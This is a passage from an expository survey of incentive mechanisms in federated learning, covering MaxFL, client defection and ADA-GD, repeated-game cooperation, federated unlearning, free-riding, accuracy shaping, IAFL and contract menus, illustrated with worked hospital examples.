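Even with MaxFL, 63 of the 100 clothing clients and about 375 of the 500 character clients were unsatisfied at the end. The experiment's design may partly explain this. MaxFL gives the largest weights to clients close to their threshold, but after round 10, clients that just missed theirs were no longer in the pool, so their weights did not matter. In the ten compulsory rounds, the server could draw at most 50 clothing clients and 100 character clients. Clients that left could return only if training on the remaining ones happened to produce a model that met their threshold. Keeping nearly satisfied clients in the pool for longer might satisfy more clients overall.

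Some of MaxFL's lead in accuracy may come from leaving out contradictory data. To make the data more heterogeneous, the team swapped labels at 30% of the clients. If one client labels shirts as bags, no single model can suit both that client and an ordinary one. FedAvg averages their contradictory updates together, while MaxFL gives little weight to clients it cannot satisfy. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this weighting from the effect of a larger pool. Real hospitals do label the same condition differently, but few federations would accept a member whose labels were simply wrong.

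In the test with unseen clients described in the previous section, replacing FedAvg with MaxFL gave the clients themselves only 0.3 points more accuracy if they could choose between the global model and their own. Their own models were almost perfect because each client had pictures from only two of the ten clothing categories.

The Twitter data are the most realistic of the three datasets, because each client is an actual user rather than an artificial split of the data, but they show the smallest effect. Among unseen clients, MaxFL had an appeal of 0.43 and FedAvg 0.37, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07 over three runs. Clients that could choose their model reached 57.2% accuracy with MaxFL and 57.1% with FedAvg, while guessing would give about 50%.

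On the clothing pictures, fine-tuning cut MaxFL's lead over FedAvg in appeal among unseen clients from 47 points to 17. Five fine-tuning steps raised FedAvg's appeal to 0.39 but barely changed MaxFL's, which went from 0.55 to 0.56. PerFedAvg reached 0.46. Clients that could choose had 99.5% accuracy with both MaxFL and FedAvg. A federation that already lets its members adapt the model therefore has less to gain from changing the weights.

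An institution without a model of its own stands to gain much more. In the main experiment, MaxFL's global model correctly classified 74.5% of the clothing pictures held by clients that had not taken part in training, compared with 43.1% for FedAvg. This accuracy would matter to a new clinic with no records and to a server operator who wants to offer the model to others. But such a clinic contributes nothing to training, and the 2024 version acknowledges that MaxFL does not yet set a price for using the model without contributing.

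### From hundreds of clients to a handful of silos

The experiments used 100, 308 and 500 clients, at or above the upper end of the cross-silo range of 2 to 100. Cho and colleagues present the method as suitable for both cross-silo and cross-device federations, but they note that some findings, such as the gains for unseen clients, may apply more to cross-device ones. The clients were also small, with as few as 50 records each, and the networks had only two or three hidden layers.

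In a small federation, the members who leave may hold most of the data. If five hospitals take part and the appeal is 0.4, two are satisfied and three may leave. MaxFL does not consider how much data those three hold, because its objective counts every silo equally. Suppose one set of weights satisfies three hospitals with 100 records each, and another satisfies two with 600 each. MaxFL would favor the first set, although the second would leave the server four times as many records to train on. A server could correct for this by multiplying each silo's term in the objective by its number of records. It would then maximize the share of the data that stays, but small hospitals would count for less.

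In a small federation, the server can ask each institution what it would need to stay. In MaxFL, a hospital could express its answer through ρ_k, setting it more strictly to cover its costs. But the stricter demand could work against the hospital. If it moves the gap from 0 to 3, the hospital's weight falls from 0.25 to 0.045, and the server does less to satisfy it.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version that maximizing appeal can sacrifice some clients, and suggest adjusting the threshold ρ_k to prevent this. To protect a particular silo, the server would have to move that silo's threshold closer to the silo's current loss, which gives it more weight in training. But whatever threshold the server sets, the silo will still compare the global model with its own when it decides whether to leave.

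### Later methods and later tests

Later researchers have used MaxFL mainly as a baseline, usually under its old name, IncFL. Yashwanth and colleagues argue that IncFL favours clients whose local models already resemble the global one, and that this can make the global model worse when silos differ a lot. The first claim fits the weights of unsatisfied silos, since those far from the global model have almost no influence. The opposite holds for satisfied silos, whose weight also falls when the global model performs much better than their own.

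In their experiments, IncFL had a higher participation rate than FedAvg in four of six settings. On clothing pictures, many more silos took part under IncFL, but its model was less accurate than FedAvg's. This conflicts with the original explanation that a larger pool leads to a better model. The two sets of experiments use different data splits and participation rules, so comparing them does not establish which is right, but it does show that keeping more silos does not guarantee higher accuracy.

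Yashwanth and colleagues also tested AAggFF-S, which adjusts the weights from round to round to make results more equal across silos. In all six settings, fewer than 5% of silos took part in an average round, and in four of them participation was lower than with FedAvg. Like q-FFL, AAggFF-S does not account for what each silo could achieve alone. In their own method, FedUCA, every silo reports how its satisfaction depends on its weight.

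*PLayer-FL* (2025), which personalizes a model layer by layer, also uses the measure introduced with IncFL, global model appeal, under its original name, "incentivized participation rate". It counts the clients whose model beats local training or FedAvg, on datasets that include skin images and intensive-care records. Differences between the methods on this measure were barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), while differences in how evenly they served the clients were much clearer (p below 0.005). A high rate also means something different with personalized models, because each silo can receive a model that suits it and the server no longer has to decide which silos a single model should serve.

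## Why would an institution leave a model that already works for it?

The institutions discussed so far left because the global model did not meet their needs. An institution can also leave because the model has become good enough. It keeps its copy and withdraws for good before training ends, which Han, Patel and colleagues (2023) call defection in *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning*. The server cannot take the copy back and has to finish training without that institution's data.

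Han and colleagues describe silos that spend resources on every round and gain nothing from improvements beyond their target, so they leave once they reach it. MaxFL assumes the opposite, that a silo stays once the global model beats its threshold. If silos behave as Han and colleagues describe, the large weights that MaxFL gives to silos near their threshold tend to push them past it and cause them to leave.

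### A payoff that stops growing

Han and colleagues give silo m the following payoff for taking part in r rounds and ending up with model w:

payoff = V × (1 if F_m(w) ≤ ε, otherwise 0) − C × r

Here F_m(w) is the model's average loss on the kind of data the silo sees, ε is the silo's target loss, V is the value of a model that meets the target, and C is the cost of one round, which is much smaller than V.

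Suppose a model that meets the target is worth 100,000 euros more to a hospital than its own model, and each round costs the hospital 500 euros. If the hospital reaches its target in round 40 and leaves, it is 80,000 euros ahead. If it stays until round 100, it is only 50,000 euros ahead, because it pays for 60 more rounds and gains nothing from them. Before round 40 it has a reason to stay, because if it left in round 39 it would have spent 19,500 euros without getting a usable model.

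With diminishing returns, a silo leaves while its model is still improving, once the next round's improvement is worth less than the round costs. *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (2026) simulates this in a network without a central server. Cooperation was profitable early in training, when accuracy rose quickly, but it declined as the gains shrank below the cost of computing and communication. A bonus that grew with each participant's record of cooperation reversed the decline, though in a real federation someone would have to fund it.

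In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025), three simulated clients stopped participating when their utility turned negative, which happened in round 10 under one setting of the incentive scheme and in round 42 under another. Accuracy then dropped sharply. Under a third setting, they stayed to the end.

### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure is harmless if the final model still meets the target of every silo, including the one that left. For example, a small clinic may see only patient types that a large hospital in the same federation also sees. Any model that suits the hospital also suits the clinic, so the clinic can leave without changing the result.

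A departure is harmful if the final model misses someone's target although a model that suits everyone exists. Han and colleagues show this with a model that has two parameters, x and y, and two silos:

silo 1's loss = |y|

silo 2's loss = |x − y|

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y. Silo 1's loss is zero when y is zero, and silo 2's is zero when x equals y, so (0, 0) suits both. If training starts at (1, 1), silo 2's loss is already zero, so it leaves at once. Silo 1's loss is 1 and depends only on y, so the server lowers y to zero and keeps x at 1. At (1, 0), silo 1's loss is zero and silo 2's is 1. The average loss is one half, and no other model with x = 1 has a lower average. Changing the step size or aggregation weights can't help, because the server has only silo 1 left to learn from.

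Neither silo is harmed in this example. Silo 2 has kept (1, 1) and silo 1 has (1, 0), and each model is perfect for its owner. The departure harms the server's operator, who wanted one model for everyone, and any outsider who hoped to use it. Han and colleagues describe such an operator, a government agency that recruits several dozen hospitals to study the long-term effects of COVID-19 and wants a model for the whole country.

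When an institution leaves, the remaining silos can also be worse off, because they have fewer records to learn from and may have to train for more rounds to make up for the lost data.

### Why equal weights cannot prevent it

A server is unlikely to start at a model that already suits one silo. Suppose it starts at (2, 1) instead, where both silos have a loss of 1. The gradient, which gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest, is (0, 1) for silo 1 and (1, −1) for silo 2. Their equally weighted average is (½, 0) because the y-components cancel, so the server lowers x and leaves y at 1. Silo 2's loss falls steadily while silo 1's does not improve. Near (1, 1), silo 2 leaves, and training ends near (1, 0) as before.

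Larger steps could prevent a departure from causing harm, but only by luck. Han and colleagues prove this with a variant in which silo 1's loss is y and silo 2's is x − y + α, with negative values of either counted as zero. The gradients do not depend on α, so a server that averages them with preset steps follows the same path whatever α is. Suppose one large step moves the model from (2, 1) to (−1, 1), where silo 2's loss is zero whether α is 0 or 2, and silo 2 leaves. If α is 0, its loss stays zero when y later falls to zero. If α is 2, its loss rises to 1. For any preset steps, some value of α makes the departure harmful.

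Unequal weights can work. In the original example, weights of 0.6 for silo 1 and 0.4 for silo 2 lead the model straight from (2, 1) to (0, 0), and both silos reach their target at the same time. But the right weights depend on the problem, and in the variant with α = 1 they would be about 0.57 and 0.43. The server therefore has to adjust the weights as it learns how close each silo is to leaving.

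### Holding back the silos that are nearly satisfied

Han and colleagues' method, ADA-GD, makes this adjustment in every round. Each silo reports its loss and its gradient for the current model. The server then predicts how low the silo's loss could fall if the next step served that silo alone, and treats the silo as close to leaving if

F_m(w) − η × (length of silo m's gradient) ≤ ε + δ

where η is the step size and δ is a small safety margin.

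If no silo is close, the server takes an ordinary step along the average gradient. If only some silos are close, it sums the others' gradients and uses a projection to remove every part of the sum that points along a close silo's gradient. The step is then at right angles to the close silos' gradients, so it cannot lower their losses if those are convex, and they have no satisfactory model to leave with. When every silo is close, the server stops training and returns the current model.

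The two-silo example uses a target of ε = 0.1, a margin of δ = 0.1 and a step size of η = 0.05, and starts at (2, 1). The table compares ADA-GD with equal weights.

| Stage | Model (x, y) | Silo 1's loss | Silo 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights: silo 2 leaves | (1.1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Equal weights: end | (1.1, 0.1) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ADA-GD: silo 2 is close to leaving | (1.25, 1) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
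| ADA-GD: end | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the first 30 rounds, ADA-GD also lowers only x. At (1.25, 1), it predicts that silo 2 could soon leave. Silo 1's gradient is (0, 1). The server removes the part along silo 2's gradient, which leaves (½, ½), so it now lowers x and y by equal amounts. This keeps both x − y and silo 2's loss at 0.25. After another 30 rounds, silo 1 is also close to its target, and training ends.

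ADA-GD leaves both silos with a loss of 0.25, although each wanted 0.1. The method keeps them above their target because a silo that reached it would leave. Under the all-or-nothing payoff, neither silo gains anything from a loss of 0.25. A smaller δ brings the final model closer to the target, but the server then has to take smaller steps, so training takes more rounds, each of which costs the silos money.

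### What the guarantee requires

Han and colleagues prove that under ADA-GD no silo leaves and the final average loss is at most ε + 3δ, which is 0.4 in the example. The proof assumes that every silo's loss is convex and smooth, which excludes neural networks. It also assumes that the starting model misses every silo's target and that the server receives exact gradients. Real silos estimate gradients from small batches of records and usually take many training steps between reports.

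The method requires that, at any model short of the optimum, no silo's gradient is a linear combination of the others'. Otherwise the projection can remove the whole update and leave the server no direction to move in. This condition is mild when there are only a few silos and the model has millions of parameters.

The assumption that one model is ideal for all silos is more restrictive, since hospitals' data often differ too much for it to hold. Han and colleagues point out that a large enough network can fit all the training records, but that does not make it the right model for each hospital's future patients.

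They also give no convergence rate for ADA-GD, so a hospital cannot work out how many rounds remain. This matters for the incentive because a hospital that the server is holding back incurs a cost C each round while its model does not improve. Staying is rational only while the total cost of the remaining rounds is less than V.

### How much accuracy a departure costs

Han and colleagues measured how departures affect accuracy, using FedAvg on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Silos trained a simple two-layer network and left as soon as their loss reached 0.2. Average accuracy peaked at about 46% before any silo left and fell to around 22% after 500 iterations. In further runs, accuracy was almost always lower when the loss target was easier to reach, because more silos left.

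It is unclear how different the silos' data were. The team describes the data as highly heterogeneous at q = 0.9. But under the formula in the appendix, a silo at that setting keeps 10% of its own records and draws the other 90% from a common mix, which would make the silos nearly alike.

In a test with two silos and two categories of photograph, FedAvg lost a silo around iteration 130 and its accuracy then fell considerably, while ADA-GD kept both silos and continued to improve. When each method used the largest step size at which no silo left, ADA-GD took considerably larger steps and produced the better model.

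In these experiments, the server could not return to an earlier model. A real server could save the 46% model and go back to it, but it would have to identify the best version, and the silo that left would no longer be there to test it.

In *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025) simulated 4 to 10 organizations, or silos, training a model together. They studied crashes and misconfigurations, but the server loses the same data when a silo leaves by choice. One silo, usually the one with the most data, took part in only 2 of 20 rounds. The model scored better on the remaining silos' data alone than when the absent silo's data was included. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, this happened only if the silos held very different categories. A server that picks its best version by the remaining members' scores may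 therefore choose a model that has become worse for the silo that left.

The model also lost the improvement from the silo's participation within a few rounds after the silo stopped. Taking part in two rounds at the end of training improved the final model more than taking part in two at the start. A silo that leaves because the model already works for it does so before training ends, so much of its contribution may fade.

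Stricker and colleagues also estimated each silo's Shapley value after the first two rounds. The estimates correctly identified the silo whose absence would do the most damage, but were less reliable in ranking the rest. A server could use them to decide which member to hold on to, but to calculate them it needs its own test data, which few real federations can provide.

### Would an institution really leave halfway?

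Han and colleagues write that defection "is not an issue in cross-silo FL", and they place their own hospital example somewhere between the cross-silo and cross-device settings. Institutions in cross-silo FL usually start the project themselves and pay the server to combine their models. Contracts also bind the members of working federations, and a hospital that leaves halfway has already paid most of its costs.

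But a contract covers a limited period, and the model goes out of date as new data arrive. Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021) point out in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that institutions such as drug companies, banks and hospitals retrain their models every month or even every week. Each retraining gives a member another chance to leave or to contribute less.

Because models need renewal, the other institutions can also threaten to exclude a member that leaves early. The hospital that reached its target in round 40 would save 30,000 euros by skipping the last 60 rounds. If the others then excluded it for good, it would lose 50,000 euros on every later project. Let d be the value of the next project relative to the current one, including the chance that it takes place at all. The total loss is then worth d/(1 − d) × 50,000 euros today, which exceeds 30,000 if d is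 above 0.375. The threat works only if the hospital's copy of the model loses its value, since exclusion costs the hospital nothing if the old model still meets the target next year.

### Contributing over many projects

Zhang and colleagues analyze this kind of threat for institutions that choose how much data to use in each project. A silo has a reason to free-ride in a single project, and they prove that this one-off game has a unique Nash equilibrium with up to three groups: silos that train on all their data, at most one that uses part of its data, and free-riders that use none.

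The three hospitals in Alkarmi and colleagues' setting, where each record costs its owner 0.001, show how repetition changes this.

| What happens in one project | A hospital's utility |
|---|---|
| All three contribute 43 records | 0.869 |
| It contributes none, and the others 43 each | 0.893 |
| One-off equilibrium: 62 records in total, shared equally | 0.853 |
| It trains alone | 0.812 |

In a single project, each hospital prefers to free-ride on the other two, and total contributions fall from 129 records to 62. If the hospitals expect further projects, they can agree to contribute 43 records each, and to return to the one-off equilibrium for good once anyone breaks the agreement. Cooperating forever is worth 0.869/(1 − d). Free-riding once and then living with the consequences is worth 0.893 + d × 0.853/(1 − d). Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if

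d ≥ (0.893 − 0.869)/(0.893 − 0.853) ≈ 0.6

If the others expelled the free-rider instead, its later utility would be 0.812 and d would need to be only about 0.29. Suppose a hospital values next year's project at 90% of this year's and thinks there is a 60% chance it will happen. Then d is 0.54, so the threat of expulsion is enough, but the threat of a return to the one-off equilibrium is not.

The weaker threat can fail for another reason. When the hospitals are identical, any division of the 62 records is an equilibrium, including one in which a single hospital supplies them all. The two free-riders then have a utility of 0.874, more than the 0.869 they would get by contributing 43 records each, so the threat of returning to that equilibrium does not deter them. But if they contribute only 30 records each and the third hospital contributes 70, all three are better off than in that equilibrium,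 and the agreement holds if d is at least about 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues look for the agreement of this kind that leaves the fewest free-riders. In a simulation with 200 silos, their method reduced the number of free-riders from 137 to 1. They assume that all silos draw data from the same distribution and know each other's costs and contributions. In a real federation, the other members can't easily see how many records a hospital trained on, so they may not notice when it breaks the agreement.

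*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) models how participation responds to a federation's rules and finds tipping points, where a slightly stronger sanction can set off a chain of exits. Excessive enforcement can also discourage honest cooperation.

### Leaving and coming back

In *Understanding Partnership Formation and Repeated Contributions in Federated Learning*, Bi, Gupta and Yang (2024) model long-term partnerships as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better in any single round by not cooperating. Yi and colleagues object that silos cannot leave the federation in this model or in that of Zhang and colleagues. Yi and colleagues instead let each silo choose in every period whether to join or train alone. Joining reduces the noise in a silo's estimate but adds an error equal to the distance between the silo's average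 and the federation's.

In equilibrium, either no silo joins or a group of silos with similar data does. Yi and colleagues show that the silos can sustain this group forever by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone deviates. The threat adds little, since no member gains by leaving even in a single period. The threat also requires every silo to know all the others' data averages and choices, and to agree on which group should form.

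Under one proposed rule, the server announces the number of members and their average after each period. Each silo then joins or leaves if it would have done better with the opposite choice. Suppose five hospitals have averages of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, and each would have an expected error of 1 if it trained alone. If all five start as members, the outer two leave after the first period and the middle three stay for good.

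If the first four hospitals start as members, the federation never settles. The hospitals at 0 and 1.8 leave because their cost as members is 1.15. Each then calculates that it could rejoin at a cost of 0.93, but both return at the same time and the cost is 1.15 again. Yi and colleagues prove that the rule always ends up within one member of an equilibrium, unless nobody joins at the start, in which case nobody ever does. Their model assigns no cost to switching, but a real hospital would have to go through another approval process, which would probably stop the cycle.

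### Taking the data back

An institution that leaves may also ask the server to remove the influence of its data from the model. This is called federated unlearning, and it usually requires the remaining members to do more training. *Strategic Data Revocation in Federated Unlearning* (2023) gives reasons for such a request, including that the model's benefits may not justify taking part and that withdrawing data after training can reduce the resulting privacy loss. An institution could therefore benefit from the model first and then recover some of the privacy it gave up.

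A contract cannot easily settle in advance whether an institution will stay. *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* (2023) explains that a participant's privacy cost depends on how unusual its data are, and that it may discover this only from its loss after training. The server therefore has to design the payments for joining and staying jointly, although it makes them at different times.

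Removing a silo's data from a shared model does the most harm to members with similar data. *Beyond Right to be Forgotten* (2024) reports a performance loss of up to 13.34% for some of them and proposes paying the most important silos to stay. *FedShard* (2025) describes how one withdrawal can lead to others, because a remaining member stays only if its loss of performance plus its share of the cost of unlearning is smaller than what it would lose by leaving too. An attacker could exploit this by joining with data similar to a target's and then demanding that its own data be removed.

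*Federated Unlearning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that if a federation pays members to stay, they may threaten to withdraw to collect the payment.

Some withdrawals are temporary. *HermesHFL* (2026) gives the example of a news organization that suspends its participation in a shared news-analysis service while the authorization of an editorial source is under review. Its data hardly change in the meantime, so its past contribution is a good predictor of what it will add when it returns, and retraining the model from scratch without it would be excessive. Permanently excluding every member that leaves would needlessly lose members like this one, but always readmitting them would remove the threat that discourages others from leaving.

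## How can a server reward contribution and stop free-riding?

An institution can stay in a federation, supply very little data and still receive the same model as everyone else. To discourage this, a server can give contributors a better model than it gives the others, or pay them.

### Three hospitals that share one model

The problem is clearer in the earlier example of three hospitals with equally useful records if each record costs 0.01 to label instead of 0.001. A model trained on S records still has an accuracy of 1 − (S + 1)^(−1/2), and utility is still accuracy minus costs. The calculation allows fractions of a record.

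With S records, one more raises accuracy by about ½ × (S + 1)^(−3/2). A hospital working alone labels records until that gain falls to 0.01, at S = 50^(2/3) − 1, or about 12.6.

If the three hospitals share one model, each hospital's gain from labelling another record depends on the total in the pool. Once the pool holds 12.6 records, no hospital gains by labelling another, so the pool stops growing at the size one hospital would have reached alone. Social welfare is highest when the combined gain to all three hospitals from one more record equals the cost of that record. Then 3 × ½ × (S + 1)^(−3/2) = 0.01, so S is 150^(2/3) − 1, or about 27.2.

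| Situation | Records behind each model | Accuracy | Utility of each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 12.6 | 0.729 | 0.603 |
| One shared model, costs split equally | 12.6 | 0.729 | 0.687 |
| Highest social welfare | 27.2 | 0.812 | 0.721 |

Sharing saves the hospitals money but doesn't improve the model. As in the earlier example, the hospitals would not keep a promise to share the work. If the other two labelled 9.1 records each, a hospital that labelled nothing would have a utility of 0.772, more than the 0.721 it gets by keeping the promise.

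Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) prove in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* that if costs differ, only the silo with the lowest cost contributes anything, an outcome they call catastrophic free-riding. Suppose a record costs the three hospitals 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012. Alone, they would label 12.6, 11.7 and 11.0 records. When they share, the first still labels 12.6, which is more than either of the others would have labeled, so the others contribute nothing. Each of them has a utility of 0.729, while the first has 0.603, the same as it would have alone.

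Free-riding can also prevent a project from starting. Suppose a model is useless below an accuracy of 0.65, perhaps because a regulator would not approve it, and only the accuracy above that level has value. A hospital training alone would then lose money, since its utility would be 0.603 − 0.65. If three hospitals each labelled 9.1 records, each would be better off by 0.071. But if their costs differ even slightly, the hospital with the lowest costs would have to do all the labelling, and it would rather do none. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that this defeats one of the main purposes of federated learning, solving problems that are too expensive for one institution.

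### Giving a worse model to those who contribute less

Their remedy is accuracy shaping. The server announces in advance how accurate a model each silo will get for each amount of data. It can always make a model worse, by training on only part of the data or by adding noise. For a silo that contributes m records, the rule is

accuracy received =

- a(m), if m is at most m*
- a(m*) + (c + ε) × (m − m*), if m is between m* and m_max
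- a(all records), if m is at least m_max

Here a(m) is the accuracy of a model trained on m records, m* is the number of records the silo would label on its own, c is its cost per record, and ε is a tiny bonus. A silo that contributes m* records or fewer gets no benefit from the others' data. Beyond m*, each additional record raises the accuracy the silo receives by slightly more than the record costs, so the silo keeps contributing until m_max, where its accuracy equals that of the model trained on everybody's records.

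The server can raise contributions only until a hospital would be better off alone. If all three hospitals contribute m records, each has a utility of 1 − (3m + 1)^(−1/2) − 0.01m, which must be at least 0.603, its utility alone. With 29 records each, the utility is 0.603, and with 30 it is 0.595. The limit is therefore about 29.1 records per hospital, or 87 in total.

The next table shows one hospital's options when the other two contribute 29.1 records each, ignoring the tiny bonus.

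| Records it contributes | Accuracy of the model trained on all records | Accuracy of the model it receives | Its utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.870 | 0 (no model) | 0 |
| 5 | 0.875 | 0.592 | 0.542 |
| 12.6 | 0.882 | 0.729 | 0.603 |
| 20 | 0.888 | 0.803 | 0.603 |
| 29.1 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.603 |

Once the hospital contributes 12.6 records, it is indifferent to contributing more, and the bonus persuades it to increase its contribution towards 29.1. Everyone then receives the full model, so the server never has to degrade one. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when the server knows the costs, no other rule that satisfies individual rationality collects more data.

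Maximizing data does not maximize the hospitals' welfare. Each hospital's utility is 0.603, the same as when it works alone and less than the 0.687 it had when everyone was free-riding. Accuracy rises from 0.729 to 0.894, but the cost of labelling cancels the whole gain. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the benefit goes to the people who use the model. The rule suits a government agency that wants the best possible model for a whole country, but hospitals that run their own server would have no reason to choose it.

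They could use the same threat for a more modest purpose. Suppose the server gives the full model to any hospital that contributes at least 9.1 records and leaves the others with the models they can train alone. A hospital that complies has a utility of 0.721 and one that doesn't has at most 0.603, so the welfare optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium. An earlier cross-silo method similarly removes organisations whose contribution falls below a minimum.

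Accuracy shaping can also help with the project that would not start under plain sharing: when only accuracy above 0.65 has value, it can lead each hospital to contribute about 23 records instead of none. But an equilibrium in which nobody contributes remains possible, because the server would then have nothing to offer as a reward. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the server could rule this out by committing some data of its own.

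The rule is stricter for efficient hospitals. A hospital that can label a record for 0.005 would label 20.5 records if it worked alone, so it must contribute that many before it gets anything from the others. Each further record then raises its accuracy by half as much. Its utility is still 0.682 instead of 0.603, so cutting costs remains worthwhile.

All of this assumes that the server knows every silo's costs and the accuracy formula, and that all records are equally useful. If costs are private, the server must let silos keep some of the gain so that they report their costs honestly (covered in a later section). When silos' data differ, Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023), in *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, design mechanisms that encourage silos to contribute data representative of the whole population.

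### Rewards during training

In the theory behind accuracy shaping, silos send their data to the server and get a model back at the end. Wu, Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, point out that degrading the final model may achieve little in federated learning, because every silo has already received a good copy during training. They also object to rewards, including payments, that arrive only after training, because silos can leave before then.

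Their method, IAFL, gives each silo its own version of the model. In every round, a silo trains its version and uploads the change. The server then averages that change with the changes of some randomly chosen other silos, and sends the result back to that silo. The share of the others' updates that a silo receives is

reward rate = (p / p_ceil)^(1 − κ), but never more than 1

Here p is the silo's contribution, p_ceil is a ceiling the server sets, and κ, between 0 and 1, controls how generously the server shares updates. In a federation of eleven hospitals, a hospital that contributes a quarter of the ceiling receives three of the ten other updates when κ is 0, five when κ is 0.5, and all ten when κ is 1. Contribution can mean the amount of data, the share of rounds a silo joins, or any other measure the members agree on.

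If the server compared each silo with the highest contributor instead of a fixed ceiling, all silos could contribute equally little and still receive everything. With the fixed ceiling, however, no silo has a reason to contribute more than that amount.

Giving out worse models causes what Wu and colleagues call error propagation. A silo with a poor version of the model computes poor updates, which end up in everyone else's versions. Their analysis guarantees that the versions reach the best possible model only if every silo contributes at the ceiling. To fix this, the server replaces each silo's version with a common reference model with a small probability q in each round. All silos then reach the best model in the long run, and contribution determines only how good their models are along the way.

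Wu and colleagues tested IAFL with 50 simulated clients in 29 combinations of dataset and data split. They measured the share of clients whose model was at least as accurate as one the client trained alone. IAFL had the highest share, sometimes tied with other methods, in 24 combinations, and in 17 of those the share was 100%. The gap was widest on CIFAR-10 photographs when each client held only three of the ten categories. The share there was 46% with IAFL and at most 2% with each of the four other methods.

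Even so, more than half of the clients in that setting would have done better alone, although in theory none should. Wu and colleagues explain that the theory requires that a silo's reward never fall when others contribute more, but test accuracy sometimes falls. They also assume that a client whose data cover only a few categories wants a model for every category, which would not be true of every hospital.

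A second measure was how closely the accuracy of a client's final model followed the quality of its own data. IAFL did best on this measure in about half of the settings. When clients differed mainly in how much data they had, as hospitals usually do, its rewards followed data quality less closely than those of the method from *Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2022), which also rewards clients with better models instead of money. But that method needs a shared validation set to rank the clients, and few federations have one.

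The experiments also included a free-rider, a client with a reward rate of 0.09. Without resets, its model reached 4.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when κ was 0, and 19.2% when κ was 0.8. With resets, the free-rider occasionally received a good model, which then got worse as poor updates came in.

However, a free-rider could notice the model's sudden improvement on its own records, save that copy and ignore later updates. At the recommended reset probability of 0.01, it would wait 100 rounds on average for a reset, and it would have a 63% chance of at least one in the last 100 rounds of training. The resets therefore allow some of the free-riding that the method otherwise prevents, and the experiments did not test a free-rider that keeps its best model.

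The method is also coarser in a small federation, because the server rounds up the number of updates it shares. Among three hospitals, one that contributes almost nothing still receives one of the other two updates in every round. The server chooses that update at random, so over time the hospital learns from both of the others.

### Contributions that adjust during training

*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) lets silos revise their contributions while the model trains, whereas in the mechanisms above each silo decides how much to contribute and then receives a reward. At the start of each round, the server sends out the global model and the number of records each silo currently uses. Each silo trains on its current number of records, chosen at random from its own data. It then compares the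 benefit of using one more record with the cost, and raises or lowers its number accordingly, within a fixed minimum and maximum. The server uses the new numbers as aggregation weights.

Suppose the three hospitals, whose records cost 0.01 each, start with 20 records apiece. With 60 records in the pool, another one would add only about 0.001 to the accuracy, so all three contribute fewer. They keep reducing their contributions until each provides 4.2 records, for a total of 12.6, which is the free-riding equilibrium. The method makes free-riding predictable but does not prevent it, because it changes neither the hospitals' costs nor the model they receive.

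The starting point also affects how much each hospital contributes. If the hospitals start with 20, 10 and 0 records, the first two reduce their numbers by the same amount each round and end up with about 11.3 and 1.3. The third stays at zero.

Maleki and colleagues prove their strongest results for strongly monotone games. Roughly, these are games in which a silo's incentive to add records weakens as it adds them, and the other silos' choices do not outweigh this effect. Such a game has only one equilibrium, and the distance between it and the silos' choices shrinks by at least a fixed percentage every round. The aggregation weights settle at the same pace. If the losses are convex, the model approaches the lowest possible loss. For neural networks, the guarantee is only that the model approaches one that no small change would improve. Halving the permitted error can require four times as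 many rounds.

The three-hospital game doesn't qualify, because any division of the 12.6 records is an equilibrium. For such games, Maleki and colleagues add a term that steers the silos towards the equilibrium that scores best on a chosen measure of welfare. This could produce an equal split but could not raise the total to 27.2, which is not an equilibrium. The proof for neural networks in these games also assumes, without proof, that the contributions converge.

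In one experiment with five clients and images of digits, a method meant to retain participants led three clients to contribute their maximum, 46,000 images in total, and the other two to contribute nothing. Under the experiment's payoff, a silo gains the same amount from each record it contributes, however much the others supply. Each client therefore contributes either its maximum or nothing, and free-riding of the kind in the three-hospital example cannot arise. The welfare formula is also questionable. Maleki and colleagues say that it rewards large total contributions, but its value grows with the total and their method minimizes it, so it should favour smaller totals.

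They acknowledge that the method counts only the number of records a silo uses, not their quality. The model also mainly reflects the silos that contribute most, because each silo's weight increases with its contribution. A silo whose contribution ends at zero has no influence on the model it receives.

### Contracts and prices

Money can reward a silo without making anyone's model worse. *CoSIFL* (2025) lists several ways to distribute it, including contests in which silos share a prize in proportion to their contributions, and reputation schemes that adjust a silo's reward to its past record. Murhekar and colleagues base payments on the Shapley value, which the next section examines. The survey *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (2021) notes that higher rewards attract more data owners but cost more for whoever wants the model.

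The server can offer a menu of contracts and let each silo choose one. Suppose labelling a record costs one hospital 5 euros and another 10 euros, and the server doesn't know which is which. It could offer 1,000 euros for 100 records or 2,000 euros for 300. The higher-cost hospital breaks even on the small contract and would lose 1,000 euros on the large one. The lower-cost hospital makes 500 euros on either, so it would choose the large one if the server added a few euros to it. The server then pays about 500 euros more than that hospital's costs because it can't tell the two apart. In *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021) design menus for silos whose data quality and computing effort are both private, and look for the cheapest menu that leads every silo to accept the contract meant for it.

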